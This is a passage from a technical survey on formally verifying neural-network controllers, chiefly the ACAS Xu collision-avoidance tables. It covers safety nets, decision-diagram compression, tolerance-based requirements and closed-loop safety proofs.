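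It is unclear how many of the VerticalCAS violations are boundary counterexamples. The envelope permits both "climb" and "descend" where both are safe, so a misplaced switch there causes no violation. Where two safe regions only touch, the envelope is as exact as the requirement Reluplex checked. It is also stricter in one way, because each advisory must be safe without correction by later ones. Using safeable regions instead would enlarge the allowed sets, but the edges of those regions can also touch.

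### Allowing what the neighbouring table entries advise

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) takes the set of allowed actions from the reference policy instead of from a safety proof. It treats the ACAS Xu table as the requirement because the table is part of the system's published standard. Its design combines neural networks with a safety net, a stored piece of the table that replaces the network wherever their outputs might differ.

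They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table. For each box, they compare the advisories that the network can give anywhere inside with those that the table gives at the corners. The network passes if the table's advisories include all of the network's.

Suppose a table has altitude points every 50 feet, with "climb" at −25 feet and "descend" at 25 and 75 feet. The network may output either action between −25 and 25 feet, but only "descend" from 25 to 75 feet. A network that switches from "climb" to "descend" at 3 or 20 feet passes, but one that switches at 30 feet fails. If the table's points were at −50, 0 and 50 feet instead, with "climb" at 0, a switch at 3 feet would pass and a switch at −3 feet would fail. So how far the switch can move in each direction depends on where the grid points lie.

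The full division has about 36.8 million boxes. To make the problem smaller, Damour and colleagues fixed the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero. This left 304,000 boxes over distance, bearing and relative heading. In 87% of them the table gives a single advisory, so the network must match it throughout the box. The other 13%, about 40,000 boxes, allow more than one advisory.

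DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds, first tried all the boxes. This took 14 to 16 minutes, and it succeeded quickly where the scores of the advisories were far apart. Two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then worked on the undecided boxes for another 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. Most of the undecided boxes were in areas where the system orders a turn and several scores are close.

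Any box that still lacks a proof goes into the safety net. In flight, the software checks whether the current state lies in a stored box, and uses the table if it does and the network if it doesn't. An engineer therefore doesn't have to investigate whether a counterexample is false, as they would elsewhere, because the system can rely on the table in that box whether or not the network was wrong there.

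Storing the position of each box takes 24 bytes, since a box is defined by two corners with three coordinates each, at four bytes per coordinate. The paper gives a total of 974 kB for networks of the type used in the Reluplex study, which would be about 40,600 boxes. For two newly trained designs it gives 4.1 and 4.0 kB, or about 170 boxes each. The advisories or scores stored with each box take additional space.

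The two small figures are uncertain. Christensen and colleagues, who describe the same study in their own paper on safety nets, give 162 kB and 39 kB, which would be about 6,750 and 1,625 boxes. They also put the networks at roughly 122 and 218 MB, which is far too much for the layers described. A network with five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs has 13,305 parameters and takes up 53 kB, so 45 of them need only 2.4 MB. The safety net is small for this one pair of speeds, whichever figures for it are right.

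It is likely to be much larger for the whole system. The full division has 121 times as many boxes, and every box must also cover a range of speeds. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, because the advisories at lower speeds are similar. This is a reason to expect similar results at other speeds, but not a proof of the property there.

They also describe the combined system's outputs as guaranteed to be "exactly the same" as the table's. This holds where the table gives a single advisory. In the remaining boxes, the network may give any of the corner advisories at any point, so it can advise a left turn where the nearest table entry is a right turn. The table has about 40 bearings for a full circle, so neighbouring bearings are on average about nine degrees apart, or almost 800 feet sideways at a distance of 5,000 feet. The ambiguous boxes are probably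 concentrated at short range, since "clear of conflict" makes up about 95% of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 feet, while strong left and strong right turns make up 38% and 36% below 5,000 feet.

The comparison with the table does not show whether both turns are safe for the aircraft throughout such a box. Damour and colleagues planned to add simulations and a closed-loop analysis to check this.

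### Choosing the network to suit the safety net

A more accurate network leaves fewer errors to store, but a larger one takes up more memory. In their August 2026 paper, Christensen and colleagues therefore varied the shape of the network to look for the smallest combined system. They tried 120 designs, which differed in the number and width of the layers, the function applied by each hidden unit, and whether the network learned all the scores or only the winning advisory. They trained each design five times.

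Three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Small networks that learned only the best advisory needed a safety net at least ten times smaller than those that learned the scores. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they tried this kind of training on only one design. ReLU units did better than two newer alternatives.

The final horizontal system takes up 4.76 MiB, including 3.22 MiB for the networks, which match the table at 99.65% of its points. The vertical system takes up 222.83 MiB, including only 1.44 MiB for the networks, which match the table at 97.77% of its points. Most of the vertical system's memory holds stored errors in an inefficient format that uses about 280 bytes per error. The researchers estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

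This design drops the allowed set and again requires exact agreement with the table. This is possible because the software rounds every measured state to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network. The network therefore has a finite set of possible inputs, and the designers can test every one without a formal verifier. Even a very poor network passes if the safety net is large enough.

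Rounding also affects where boundaries fall. If the table gives "climb" at 0 feet and "descend" at 50, the combined system switches at 25 feet, regardless of where the network alone would switch. The combined system matches the table at every grid point, but it can still switch up to half the grid spacing away from the required point.

Christensen and colleagues compressed simplified tables but compare the sizes of their systems with a full ACAS Xu table, which takes up at least 4 GiB. By that comparison, the horizontal system is almost a thousand times smaller. For the simplified tables, though, the network saves no memory compared with the simplest alternative, a plain list of the winning advisories. The horizontal table has 40 parts with 53,792 points each, so at one byte per point the list would take up 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net and its networks. The vertical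 table has about 36.5 million points in total, so its list would need 35 MiB, or 17 MiB at half a byte per advisory.

However, the researchers estimate that one part of a complete ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion states, too many to store as a plain list on current avionics hardware. They caution that a production system would also need a considerably larger safety net than theirs, and they did not build one.

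### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, argue against approximating the table. Their method gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point and uses no neural network, so it has no training error and needs no safety net.

A binary decision diagram finds an answer through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, and it stores any repeated part of the sequence only once. Suppose a table lists "climb" for altitude bands 0 to 3 and "descend" for bands 4 to 7. Written with three binary digits, the band number starts with 0 in the lower four bands and 1 in the upper four, so one test of the first digit replaces all eight entries.

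The ACAS Xu table has six inputs apart from the previous advisory, and 30 binary digits are enough to encode them. Large areas of the table share an advisory, so many questions about these digits are unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues number the grid points so that neighbours differ in only one digit, which helps to merge adjacent areas in the diagram. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For one of the five tables, a better order cut it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

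Each diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for each original table. The diagrams are smaller partly because they store only the winning advisory and not the scores. The researchers put the fairer figure for a table at about 94 MB, which is still 34 to 52 times the size of a diagram. Networks alone would need 0.5 MB per table. For networks with a safety net, the researchers give a figure of at least 65 MB, even with one input held fixed. That figure comes from a 2023 thesis by Arthur Clavière, one of the designers of the 2021 system.

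Boniol and colleagues also tested five of the 45 networks from the Reluplex study against the tables of the certified system. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but on only 57–70% of the states where they order a turn. This is much worse than the 90–94% that Julian, Lopez and colleagues reported for turns with their single large network. Poor approximation may not explain all of the difference, because the five networks were trained on a prototype rather than the certified system. But the result still shows that high overall agreement can hide poor agreement where the aircraft has to manoeuvre.

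Exact diagrams also simplify verification. To check a property, the program combines the diagram of the system with a diagram of the forbidden cases and tests whether any case appears in both. Any such case is a real violation by the table, so false counterexamples from loose bounds cannot occur.

Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from the Reluplex study in this way and found that four of them fail on at least one table. They conclude that properties proved for the networks can be false for the tables the networks approximate. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The check must have used altered versions of φ₁ and φ₂, because φ₁ limits the score of "clear of conflict" and φ₂ concerns the worst-scoring action, and the diagrams record neither scores nor rankings. Katz and colleagues tested φ₅ and φ₇ only on networks used after "clear of conflict", whereas the tables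 violate these two properties only after other advisories.

The table satisfies φ₈ everywhere, so the check confirms Katz and colleagues' conclusion that the violation was a fault in the network.

The main weakness of the diagrams is that they discard the scores. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each of them before it chooses an advisory, so knowing only the winning advisory for each intruder is not enough. The best advisory may be a left turn for one intruder and a right turn for another, while flying straight is the best compromise. Storing the scores would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams much larger. The method currently works only for encounters with a single intruder. The safety nets of Christensen and colleagues have the same limitation because their networks also learn only the winning advisory.

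On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average and the networks took 72 to 514. Both times are negligible for a system that makes one decision a second, so speed is not a reason to choose one method over the other. The diagrams' times varied less, though, which matters for certification.

Whether the diagram is exact also depends on how the aircraft uses the table between grid points. Boniol and colleagues describe a system that takes the nearest entry, and the diagram reproduces that system's behaviour everywhere. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original implementations interpolate the scores between entries. A diagram without scores cannot reproduce this interpolation, so it would match such a system only at the grid points.

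A diagram removes the boundary problem if the requirement is agreement with the table, but not if the requirement is that the aircraft stay apart. In the simplified level-intruder encounter, the required switching altitude rises by 3.1 feet for every foot per second of climb rate, but a table with nearest-entry lookup can switch only at fixed altitudes halfway between its grid points. A table that approximates this line in steps violates the exact requirement next to almost every step, just as a network does, and a perfect copy of the table violates it in the same places.

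## Requirements with a numerical tolerance

An allowed set lists the actions that a network may take at each input. Engineers can also keep a single required action and set a numerical tolerance for deviations from it. The tolerance can apply to the input, the score or the output. Engineers can use it to loosen the requirement or to tighten the training, which have opposite effects on safety.

### Three places for the number

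Let a\*(x) be the action that the reference policy selects at input x, and N(x) the action that the network selects.

An input band exempts inputs close to the place where the reference policy switches. If D(x) is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary of the reference policy, the requirement is

N(x) = a\*(x) for every x with D(x) ≥ r.

In the level-flight example, the reference policy switches at h = 0 and the network at 3 feet. The network passes with r = 5, because it is wrong only between 0 and 3 feet. With r = 2, it fails at 2.5 feet. If the inputs have different units, the engineer must also choose a scale, for example by counting one second as 25 feet, the height an aircraft gains in that time when climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. Researchers who verified networks for ACAS sXu, the family's version for small drones, left out strips of this kind.

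A band is cruder than an allowed set because it places no requirement on the network's output inside the band. At h = 0, a network passes whether it outputs "clear of conflict" or orders a climb. A second query can fix this by forbidding "clear of conflict" inside the band.

A score margin judges a choice by how much worse it is than the best one, according to the reference scores Q:

Q(x, N(x)) ≥ max Q(x, a) − ε for every x,

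where the maximum is over all actions a. Suppose the table scores "climb" at 10.0, "descend" at 9.7 and "clear of conflict" at 9.2. With ε = 0.4, the network may climb or descend but may not give "clear of conflict". The margin therefore produces an allowed set at each input, and the engineer can run the same queries as for any other allowed set.

Where two scores stay close over a wide area, even a small margin acts like a very wide band. If the gap between the scores grows by 0.0001 per foot, a margin of 0.05 is equivalent to a band of 500 feet. The ACAS X scores penalise needless alerts and reversals as well as danger. If they measured only danger, such a wide band would be reasonable. Suppose a near midair collision lowers the score by one point. An action that scores 0.05 less than the best might only cause some extra alerts, or it might raise the probability of a near midair collision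 by five percentage points.

Losses also add up over an encounter. A network that loses up to 0.05 points at each of 40 decisions can lose 2 points in total, which is twice the penalty for a collision. A small margin on each decision may therefore guarantee nothing about the whole encounter.

For a controller that outputs a number u instead of choosing from a list, the natural form is an output tolerance:

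|u(x) − u\*(x)| ≤ δ for every x,

where u\* is the reference output. This works well if the reference output changes continuously. If the required acceleration jumps from −8 to +8 feet per second squared, a continuous network must miss one of the two values by at least 8 at the jump. No smaller tolerance is achievable there, so the engineer has to add an input band around the jump.

### From score errors to bad choices

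As mentioned earlier, a network whose scores are all within e of the reference chooses an action at most 2e worse than the best. To see why, let a be the best action according to the reference, b the network's choice, and Q̂ the network's scores. Then

Q(b) ≥ Q̂(b) − e ≥ Q̂(a) − e ≥ Q(a) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the error bound. The middle step holds because the network chose b, so it scored b at least as high as a.

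With the scores above and e = 0.2, the network's score for "climb" can be as low as 9.8 and its score for "descend" as high as 9.9. The network may therefore choose "descend", which is 0.3 worse than "climb" and within the limit of 0.4. The score for "clear of conflict" can reach only 9.4, so the network never chooses it. An engineer who has proved that e = 0.2 knows that the network meets a score margin of 0.4.

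A network can make perfect choices even when its scores have large errors. For example, adding 100 to all of its scores leaves every choice unchanged. If the bound on score error is too large to be useful, checking the choices directly may still succeed.

An average error cannot replace e. Suppose a network has a mean squared error of 0.0001 over the table. Its error might be 0.01 everywhere, and then no choice is more than 0.02 worse than the best. The mean squared error would also be 0.0001 if the network were perfect at 9,999 of every 10,000 states and wrong by 1 at the other, where its choice could be 2 points worse. A table with 120 million states would then have 12,000 bad ones, and they could all lie next to each other.

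The mean absolute error limits how common large errors can be. If it is 0.01, at most a tenth of the states can have an error of 0.1 or more, because a larger share would push the mean above 0.01. But the mean does not show which states have these large errors.

The error between table entries can exceed the largest error at any entry. Suppose the entries are 50 feet apart and the network's and the reference's scores can each change by at most 0.01 per foot. The error can then grow by up to 0.02 for every foot from the nearest entry, which is at most 25 feet away. If the error is at most 0.1 at the entries, it is only guaranteed to be at most 0.1 + 25 × 0.02 = 0.6 between them.

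### Proving a tolerance on a continuous output

In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) presented what they described as the first proof that a network's output is correct within a stated tolerance for every input of interest. Earlier work had mostly proved that an output stays stable when the input changes slightly, but a stable output can still be wrong.

The network estimated how far a camera was from the centreline of a road and which way it was pointing, using a simulated 32 × 32 pixel image. The offset could be up to 40 units to either side, with one unit equal to about 5 centimetres, and the angle up to 60 degrees. The network was not itself a controller, but many controllers depend on estimates like these.

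They divided the possible camera positions into 960,000 cells, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. For each cell they calculated the range of every pixel, then the range of the network's output over all images within those pixel ranges. They calculated the output range with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that represents the state of each uncertain ReLU by a whole number. For example, if the true offset in a cell is between 10.0 and 10.1 and the network's estimate is between 9.8 and 10.4, the error is at most 0.4.

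The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units (about 63 centimetres) and that the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. The largest errors found by sampling were 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees. A requirement with an offset tolerance below 9.12 units is therefore false, and one with a tolerance of 12.66 units is true. Between those values the result is open, because the bounds are not exact. Even a perfect network would get an error bound of 0.1, the width of a cell.

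A small part of the state space determined the overall figure. The proved offset error was below 2.65 units in 99% of the state space. Most of the regions with large bounds also had large measured errors, so finer cells would not have removed those large bounds.

For a controller, the tolerance should depend on how much error the system can withstand. In *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, Li and You (2026) calculate this amount for networks that imitate model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans the sequence of actions over the next several steps that minimises an objective function, carries out the first action, and then plans again. Solving an optimisation problem at every step is slow, so engineers would like to use a network instead.

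Their main example is an object that a controller pushes along a line, with a force between −1 and 1, to bring it to rest at a target. The state x consists of its position and speed, and ‖x‖ is its distance from rest at the target. Under the original controller, the planned cost falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step. If the network's output is within δ of the original, the cost after that step is higher than it would have been by at most

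56.84 ‖x‖ δ + 246.9 δ².

Comparing the two shows that the cost still falls whenever ‖x‖ exceeds about 61δ. Progress may therefore stop within that distance of the target, and halving the output tolerance halves the distance.

Li and You's theorem permits a deviation of at most 0.0078 in this example. Half of that is needed to respect the force limits, because the original controller pushes with full force in 72% of the states, where the slightest error could exceed the limit. Li and You therefore shrink the limits by 0.0039 before training and require the network to stay within 0.0039 of the shrunken target.

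The theorem also gives a network size sufficient for this accuracy. One permitted design has 2,223 layers and a width of 666,000 units, or almost a quadrillion parameters. This is a worst-case estimate, and a far smaller network can be accurate enough. The network that Li and You trained has three hidden layers of 8 units each and 177 parameters in total.

They set a stricter limit of 0.00089 and trained the network to reduce its largest error instead of its average error. They then used mixed-integer programming to prove that the error was at most 0.0000143. With the shrunken limits included, the network's output is within 0.00091 of the original controller's, so the theorem applies. It guarantees that the object ends up in a region covering 1% of the area of the permitted starting states. In 60 simulated runs, the object entered this region within nine steps and then continued to the target,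 which the theorem does not guarantee.

This example uses the theorem's tolerance but not its network size. The tolerance determines what the engineer has to prove about a trained network, and the proof works for any network that meets the tolerance, regardless of size.

### Loosening the requirement and tightening the training

Suppose a requirement is m(x) > 0. If an engineer checks m(x) > −0.01 instead, the check allows violations smaller than 0.01. An engineer can also train the network until m(x) > 0.01 at the training points and then check m(x) > 0. That check allows no violations, and the extra 0.01 in training leaves room for errors between the training points and in the verifier's bounds. Papers call both numbers a "tolerance", so a reader has to check whether the number was used in the requirement or only in training.

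*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) uses tolerances in training. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that is zero or less at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. The system therefore cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one.

Zhao and colleagues trained a controller and its barrier B together, as two networks with 5 and 10 hidden units. In one test, a car had to follow a straight line and stay within 5 units of it. With the three tolerances for the barrier conditions set to zero, training produced a candidate that failed verification. They then required B to decrease at a rate of at least 0.01 near the zero level, and the retrained pair passed. The verifier checked the original condition both times, so the tolerance used in training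 does not weaken the proof.

The training also needed a band, because training points almost never fall exactly where B is zero. The third condition applied wherever B was between −0.01 and 0.01. This made the training stricter by adding points that had to meet the condition, whereas a band in a requirement exempts inputs.

A larger training tolerance does not always help. The rate at which B changes is the length of its gradient times the speed of the system times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of motion. With a gradient of length 1, a speed of 100 and an angle of 90.1 degrees, the rate is about −0.17, which easily meets a tolerance of 0.01. But an error of 0.2 degrees in the verifier's approximation of the gradient's direction can make the rate appear positive. Zhao and colleagues solved this by adding a tolerance on the cosine.

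Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, allow for the verifier's approximation error in another way, by changing how the controller is trained and keeping the requirement to avoid obstacles the same. "Relaxed" in their title refers to a fast verifier with loose bounds. During training, they penalise the size of the regions that the verifier calculates the vehicle might reach. Two controllers trained with different penalties moved a simulated vehicle in almost the same way, but the verifier's bounds were much tighter for the one with the larger penalty. With a simpler linear controller, the sampled paths missed the obstacles but the bounds overlapped one of them, which is the problem they wanted to avoid.

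### Solvers that answer up to a tolerance

Some solvers build a tolerance into their verdicts. If a query contains functions such as sines, no algorithm can decide every case exactly. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 that the problem becomes solvable over a bounded region if the solver may be wrong by a chosen small amount δ in one direction. They called such solvers delta-complete, and dReal is a well-known example.

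Suppose the requirement is m(x) > 0, so the solver searches for an input with m(x) ≤ 0. A delta-complete solver gives one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, and this answer is exact. "Delta-satisfiable" means only that some input has m(x) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.001, there are three cases:

- If the smallest value of m is 0.002, the solver must answer "unsatisfiable".
- If it is 0.0005, the requirement holds, but the solver may give either answer.
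- If it is zero or less, the solver must answer "delta-satisfiable".

The tolerance can therefore make the solver report a false counterexample, but it cannot make the solver miss a real one. An engineer who gets "delta-satisfiable" should evaluate m at the returned input and, if m is positive there, run the solver again with a smaller δ.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguous answer by calculating both a lower and an upper bound on the condition in each piece of the state space. If the lower bound is at least zero, the condition holds throughout the piece. If the upper bound is negative somewhere, the violation there is real. Otherwise, the program splits the piece and repeats the check on the smaller pieces.

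This was much faster than dReal, taking 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two benchmarks with two layers of 64 units, where dReal took 635 and 1,820. The hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and required three million pieces. Pieces needed the most splitting where the condition or the barrier function was close to zero. If the smallest value of the condition is exactly zero, splitting may never end, whereas a delta-complete solver stops with an inconclusive answer.

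### Conditions that reach zero at the resting point

Lyapunov conditions always have this problem, because the energy-like function V cannot fall any further at the resting point. With either remedy in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the tolerance of one millionth or the excluded neighbourhood, the proof no longer shows that the system comes to rest exactly at the target.

With the tolerance, the condition in the tutorial's code amounts to

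V(next) < 0.9 V(now) + 0.000001.

As long as the state stays in the checked region, V falls to about 0.00001, where the 10% decrease equals the tolerance. If V is the squared distance from the target, the system is guaranteed to get within about 0.003 of it.

The factor 0.9 is essential. The tutorial first states the condition without it, as V(next) − V(now) < ε. A system could satisfy that version while V rose by almost ε at every step, so satisfying it would prove nothing about stability. A tolerance on a decrease is useful only if the required decrease exceeds the tolerance outside some small region.

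For continuous systems, the engineer chooses two levels, c₁ < c₂, and checks only the states where V is between them. There V must fall at a rate of at least κV, and the system must not be able to leave through the sides of the checked box. The proof then shows that every path starting below c₂ drops below c₁ within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ and stays there. With c₂ = 1, c₁ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1 per second, the limit is 46 seconds. The proof doesn't show how the system behaves once it is below c₁, except that it stays there, so c₁ has to be small enough that any behaviour in that region is acceptable.

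### Using the network's own confidence

*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the usual robustness requirement for networks that label images, which is that a small disturbance must not change the label. In the relaxed version, a changed label counts as a violation only if the network's confidence in the new label is at least a threshold τ.

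In one example, the network recognised an image of a horse with 86% confidence. After a small disturbance, it labelled the image a deer, but with only 24% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, the network met the requirement for this image because no wrong label reached that level.

Confidence here is a percentage calculated from the scores y with exponentials:

100 · exp(y of the label) / Σ exp(y of each label).

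Most verifiers cannot handle this formula, so Afzal and colleagues replace it with a score margin. If the winning score leads the runner-up by less than

δ = −ln(100/τ − 1),

then the confidence is below τ. For τ = 80, the margin is 1.39. They add this test to the network as extra layers, which allows existing verifiers to check it without modification. They tried this and several related requirements on 8,870 benchmarks, the largest with a network of 138 million parameters.

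The replacement is safe but not exact. With ten labels, a lead of 1.39 guarantees a confidence of only 31%, because the other eight labels may also have high scores. The verifier can therefore return an input whose confidence is far below the 80% threshold. Such an input is a false counterexample to the relaxed requirement, so the engineer should calculate the confidence of each returned input.

Applied to a controller, this method would tolerate many boundary counterexamples, since the network's two best scores are close together near its decision boundary. But whether a mistake counts would then depend on the network's own scores. Dividing them all by 1,000 leaves every action unchanged and makes the gaps between scores tiny, so the network would pass however bad its choices were. A margin based on the reference scores avoids this problem.

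### Allowing a fraction of violations

A requirement can also permit violations at a small share of inputs:

P(the network violates the requirement at x) ≤ p,

where x is drawn from a stated distribution, often the uniform one. An engineer can prove such a statement by adding up the volumes of the boxes that the verifier has proved. Yang and Rinard's result can be read this way: for a tolerance of 2.65 units, the violating share is at most about 1%. Random sampling gives a weaker, statistical version. If 1,000 independent samples contain no violation, the share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

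The share of inputs on which the network is wrong depends heavily on which inputs the engineer includes, and adding easy cases lowers it without making any encounter safer. If the network is wrong at relative altitudes between 0 and 3 feet, it is wrong on 1.5% of the altitudes within 100 feet of the own aircraft, but only 0.02% of those within 8,000 feet.

A more serious objection is that a controller may keep steering the system into the small volume of states where the controller is wrong. Li and You give an extreme example, a set of oscillating masses described by 12 variables. The states within 0.001 of the target resting point make up less than 10⁻³⁹ of the volume they considered, so a network could meet a fraction-based requirement even if it were wrong in all of them. Yet in all 40 simulated runs, one of their networks brought the system to rest inside this region but slightly off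 the target. When runs started 0.001 from the target, the network's control cost over 1,000 steps was about 560 times that of the original controller.

The remedy was to vary the tolerance, with a strict limit near the target and a looser one farther away. A network of the same size trained this way stayed within 4% of the original controller's cost in the same test. When the target region was smallest, the network exceeded its limit at 0.6% of the test states, so the result comes from simulation, not from a proof.

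Weighting the inputs by how often they occur is better than using volume, but the weights have to come from encounters flown with the new controller, because changing the controller changes which states the aircraft reach. Rare encounters also receive little weight, even though a collision avoidance system exists to handle them.

### Choosing the number

Sensor error is one basis for an input band. Suppose the measured altitude difference can be wrong by 25 feet. An intruder measured at 10 feet above may then actually be below, so the measurement is not precise enough for a requirement to switch at exactly zero. A band of 25 feet is therefore reasonable. But the same error makes safety harder to prove, because the true difference may be 50 feet when the reading is 25 feet, and either action has to be safe at 50 feet too.

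The engineer can also measure the network's boundary error by starting from many points on the reference boundary and searching outwards until the network's action changes. If the largest distance found is 3 feet, a narrower tolerance band will fail. A wider band may also fail, because sampling may have missed a larger error. The measurement helps estimate the tolerance the network needs to pass, but it doesn't establish how much error is safe for the aircraft.

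Repeating the verification with increasing tolerances is often more informative, because it shows where the verdict changes. If all violations disappear at 4 feet, they lie in a narrow strip beside the boundary. If some remain at 400 feet, the network has a fault larger than any reasonable tolerance. If the verdict changes at a millionth of a foot, the cause is probably rounding. There may be a gap between the largest tolerance with a real counterexample and the smallest with a proof, such as the gap between 9.12 and 12.66 units for the road camera. More computation can narrow this gap, but changing the largest real error requires retraining.

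None of these methods gives an upper limit on the tolerance. That limit comes from the motion of the system, as it does for the width of an overlap between two allowed actions. For the object on a line, the allowed deviation of 0.0078 followed from how fast the cost falls. In the level-flight encounter, a band of 5 feet is harmless with 7 seconds left but has not been proved harmless with 5.6 seconds left, even if the sensor error, the measured boundary error and the verifier's results would all lead to a tolerance of 5 feet.

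## Checking that the relaxed requirement still keeps the system safe

An engineer who relaxes a requirement has to prove that the aircraft still stay apart, and the proof has to follow the encounter from one decision to the next.

### The safety induction

Let A(s) be the set of actions that the relaxed requirement allows in state s. The engineer needs a set of states S with four properties:

1. Every encounter starts in S.
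2. S contains no collision.
3. From every state s in S, every action in A(s) avoids a collision until the next decision and leads to another state in S, however the pilot and the intruder behave within the assumed limits.
4. In every state s in S, the network's action belongs to A(s).

The aircraft then never collide, because they start in S, each decision brings them back into S, and S contains no collision. A neural network verifier checks property 4. The other three properties depend only on the requirement and the motion of the aircraft.

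Property 3 covers every allowed action because the network may choose any of them. A plausible relaxation can fail this property. Suppose the system has only "climb" and "descend" at 1,500 feet per minute, and the requirement allows both if the intruder is within 5 feet of the own aircraft's altitude and at least 6 seconds remain. From level flight, either advisory held to the end leaves more than 100 feet of separation, so the relaxation seems safe.

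Suppose a level-flying intruder is at exactly the same altitude with 7 seconds left, and the network advises "climb". One second later the own aircraft is 4 feet higher and climbing at 8 feet per second. The intruder is still within 5 feet, so the requirement also allows "descend". If the network switches to "descend", the own aircraft spends the next second cancelling its climb and is then level again, 8 feet above the intruder, with 5 seconds left. Climbing from there leaves 94 feet of separation and descending leaves 78, so the encounter ends in a near midair collision either way, even though both decisions met the requirement.

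The engineer can fix this by making the allowed set depend on the climb rate, so that it excludes "descend" once the own aircraft is climbing at 8 feet per second. Continuing the climb would have left 136 feet.

To find S, the engineer can start with all collision-free states and delete every state from which some allowed action can lead to a collision or out of the set. Each deletion may cause other states to fail the same test, so the engineer repeats it until no more states are deleted. If every starting state remains in the set, the relaxed requirement is safe. If not, removing the unsafe action from A(s) may work better than deleting the state.

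The requirement cannot be relaxed at meeting points, where the network must switch at one exact place, but S does not have to contain them. If the own aircraft starts to climb 20 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, it is already about 320 feet higher when 5.6 seconds remain, and a boundary error at that moment has no effect. The engineer can therefore leave the states around the meeting point out of S, but must then prove that encounters never reach them. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point when it notes that the analysis of safeable regions ignores whether the network's own decisions ever lead to the states it flags.

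### What safeable2 leaves unproved

Safeable2, which checks only states with at least two safeable advisories, does not come with a suitable set S. Property 3 fails if S contains only the states that safeable2 checks, because a safeable advisory can lead out of S. It also fails if S includes the states with just one safeable advisory as well, because safeable2 allows every advisory in those states, including those that lead to a collision.

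A simplified version shows how this can happen. The advisories are again the ordinary and strengthened climbs and descents, and an advisory is good if holding it to the end gives at least 100 feet of separation. The own aircraft is level, the intruder is 10 feet above, and 5.3 seconds remain. Three of the four advisories are good, so the check covers this state. The network outputs the strengthened climb, which would leave about 130 feet of separation.

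One second later, only the strengthened climb is still good, so the check skips this state and does not restrict the network's output there. If the network reverses to a strengthened descent, the aircraft end up 58 feet apart, even though the network has passed the check at every state the check covers.

One repair is to allow an advisory only if the next state also has at least two acceptable advisories, and to repeat the deletion procedure until it removes no more states. The remaining set may not include every starting state. Another repair is to use a different controller, such as the table, in the states that the check skips. That controller needs its own safety proof, since the ACAS X table also gives unsafeable advisories in some states. The remaining option is to prove that this network never brings the aircraft into a skipped state, which requires analyzing the closed loop.

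### Following every encounter, cell by cell

Julian and Kochenderfer analyse the closed loop directly, without writing a requirement for single decisions. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells, and use a verifier to list every advisory that the network can give somewhere in each cell.
2. Mark the cells in which an encounter can start.
3. For each marked cell and each advisory on its list, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that this region touches for the next step.
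4. Repeat until a collision cell is marked or the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without a collision, all the cells marked up to that point form a set S that can be used in the induction. If the set never settles, the researchers advise looking for a repeating cycle, because without a steady state or a cycle the argument does not cover all future time.

The VerticalCAS analysis used 380 altitude ranges, 43 climb-rate ranges and 40 one-second time steps, giving 653,600 cells. The cells were smallest near the own aircraft's altitude. Checking nine advisories on nine networks took 52.5 million queries, which the verifier ReluVal answered in 5.54 processor-hours. The analysis started from every cell with 40 seconds left. At each step it also added the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range, because an intruder can arrive from above or below later in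 the countdown.

When the pilot accelerated at exactly the assumed rates, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The researchers continued the analysis beyond that moment because an intruder flying alongside at the same speed might never regain horizontal separation. The set of reachable states stopped changing 29 seconds later.

Trouble at a decision boundary comes mainly from assuming that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. For example, a cell might cover states in which the intruder is 0 to 10 feet above the own aircraft, which is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. The network advises "climb" if the intruder is less than 3 feet above and "descend" otherwise. When it advises "climb", one second of acceleration at 12.2 feet per second squared therefore puts the own aircraft at least 3 feet above the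 intruder.

The cell method also includes a climb towards an intruder 10 feet above. One second later the intruder is still 4 feet above, and the own aircraft is climbing towards it at 12 feet per second. The real system never reaches this state from the starting cell, but the method marks the whole cell that contains it. That cell may also lie on a decision boundary and add another wrong combination. Even without a boundary, marking whole cells enlarges the set, because the calculated region rarely ends at the edge of a cell.

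This assumption also helps with boundary counterexamples. The proof uses only the list of advisories for each cell, so it holds for any controller that chooses from the same lists. If retraining moves the boundary between two advisories from 3 feet to 7 feet within a cell, the proof still applies. The lists are a relaxed requirement, and a successful closed-loop analysis proves that this requirement is safe.

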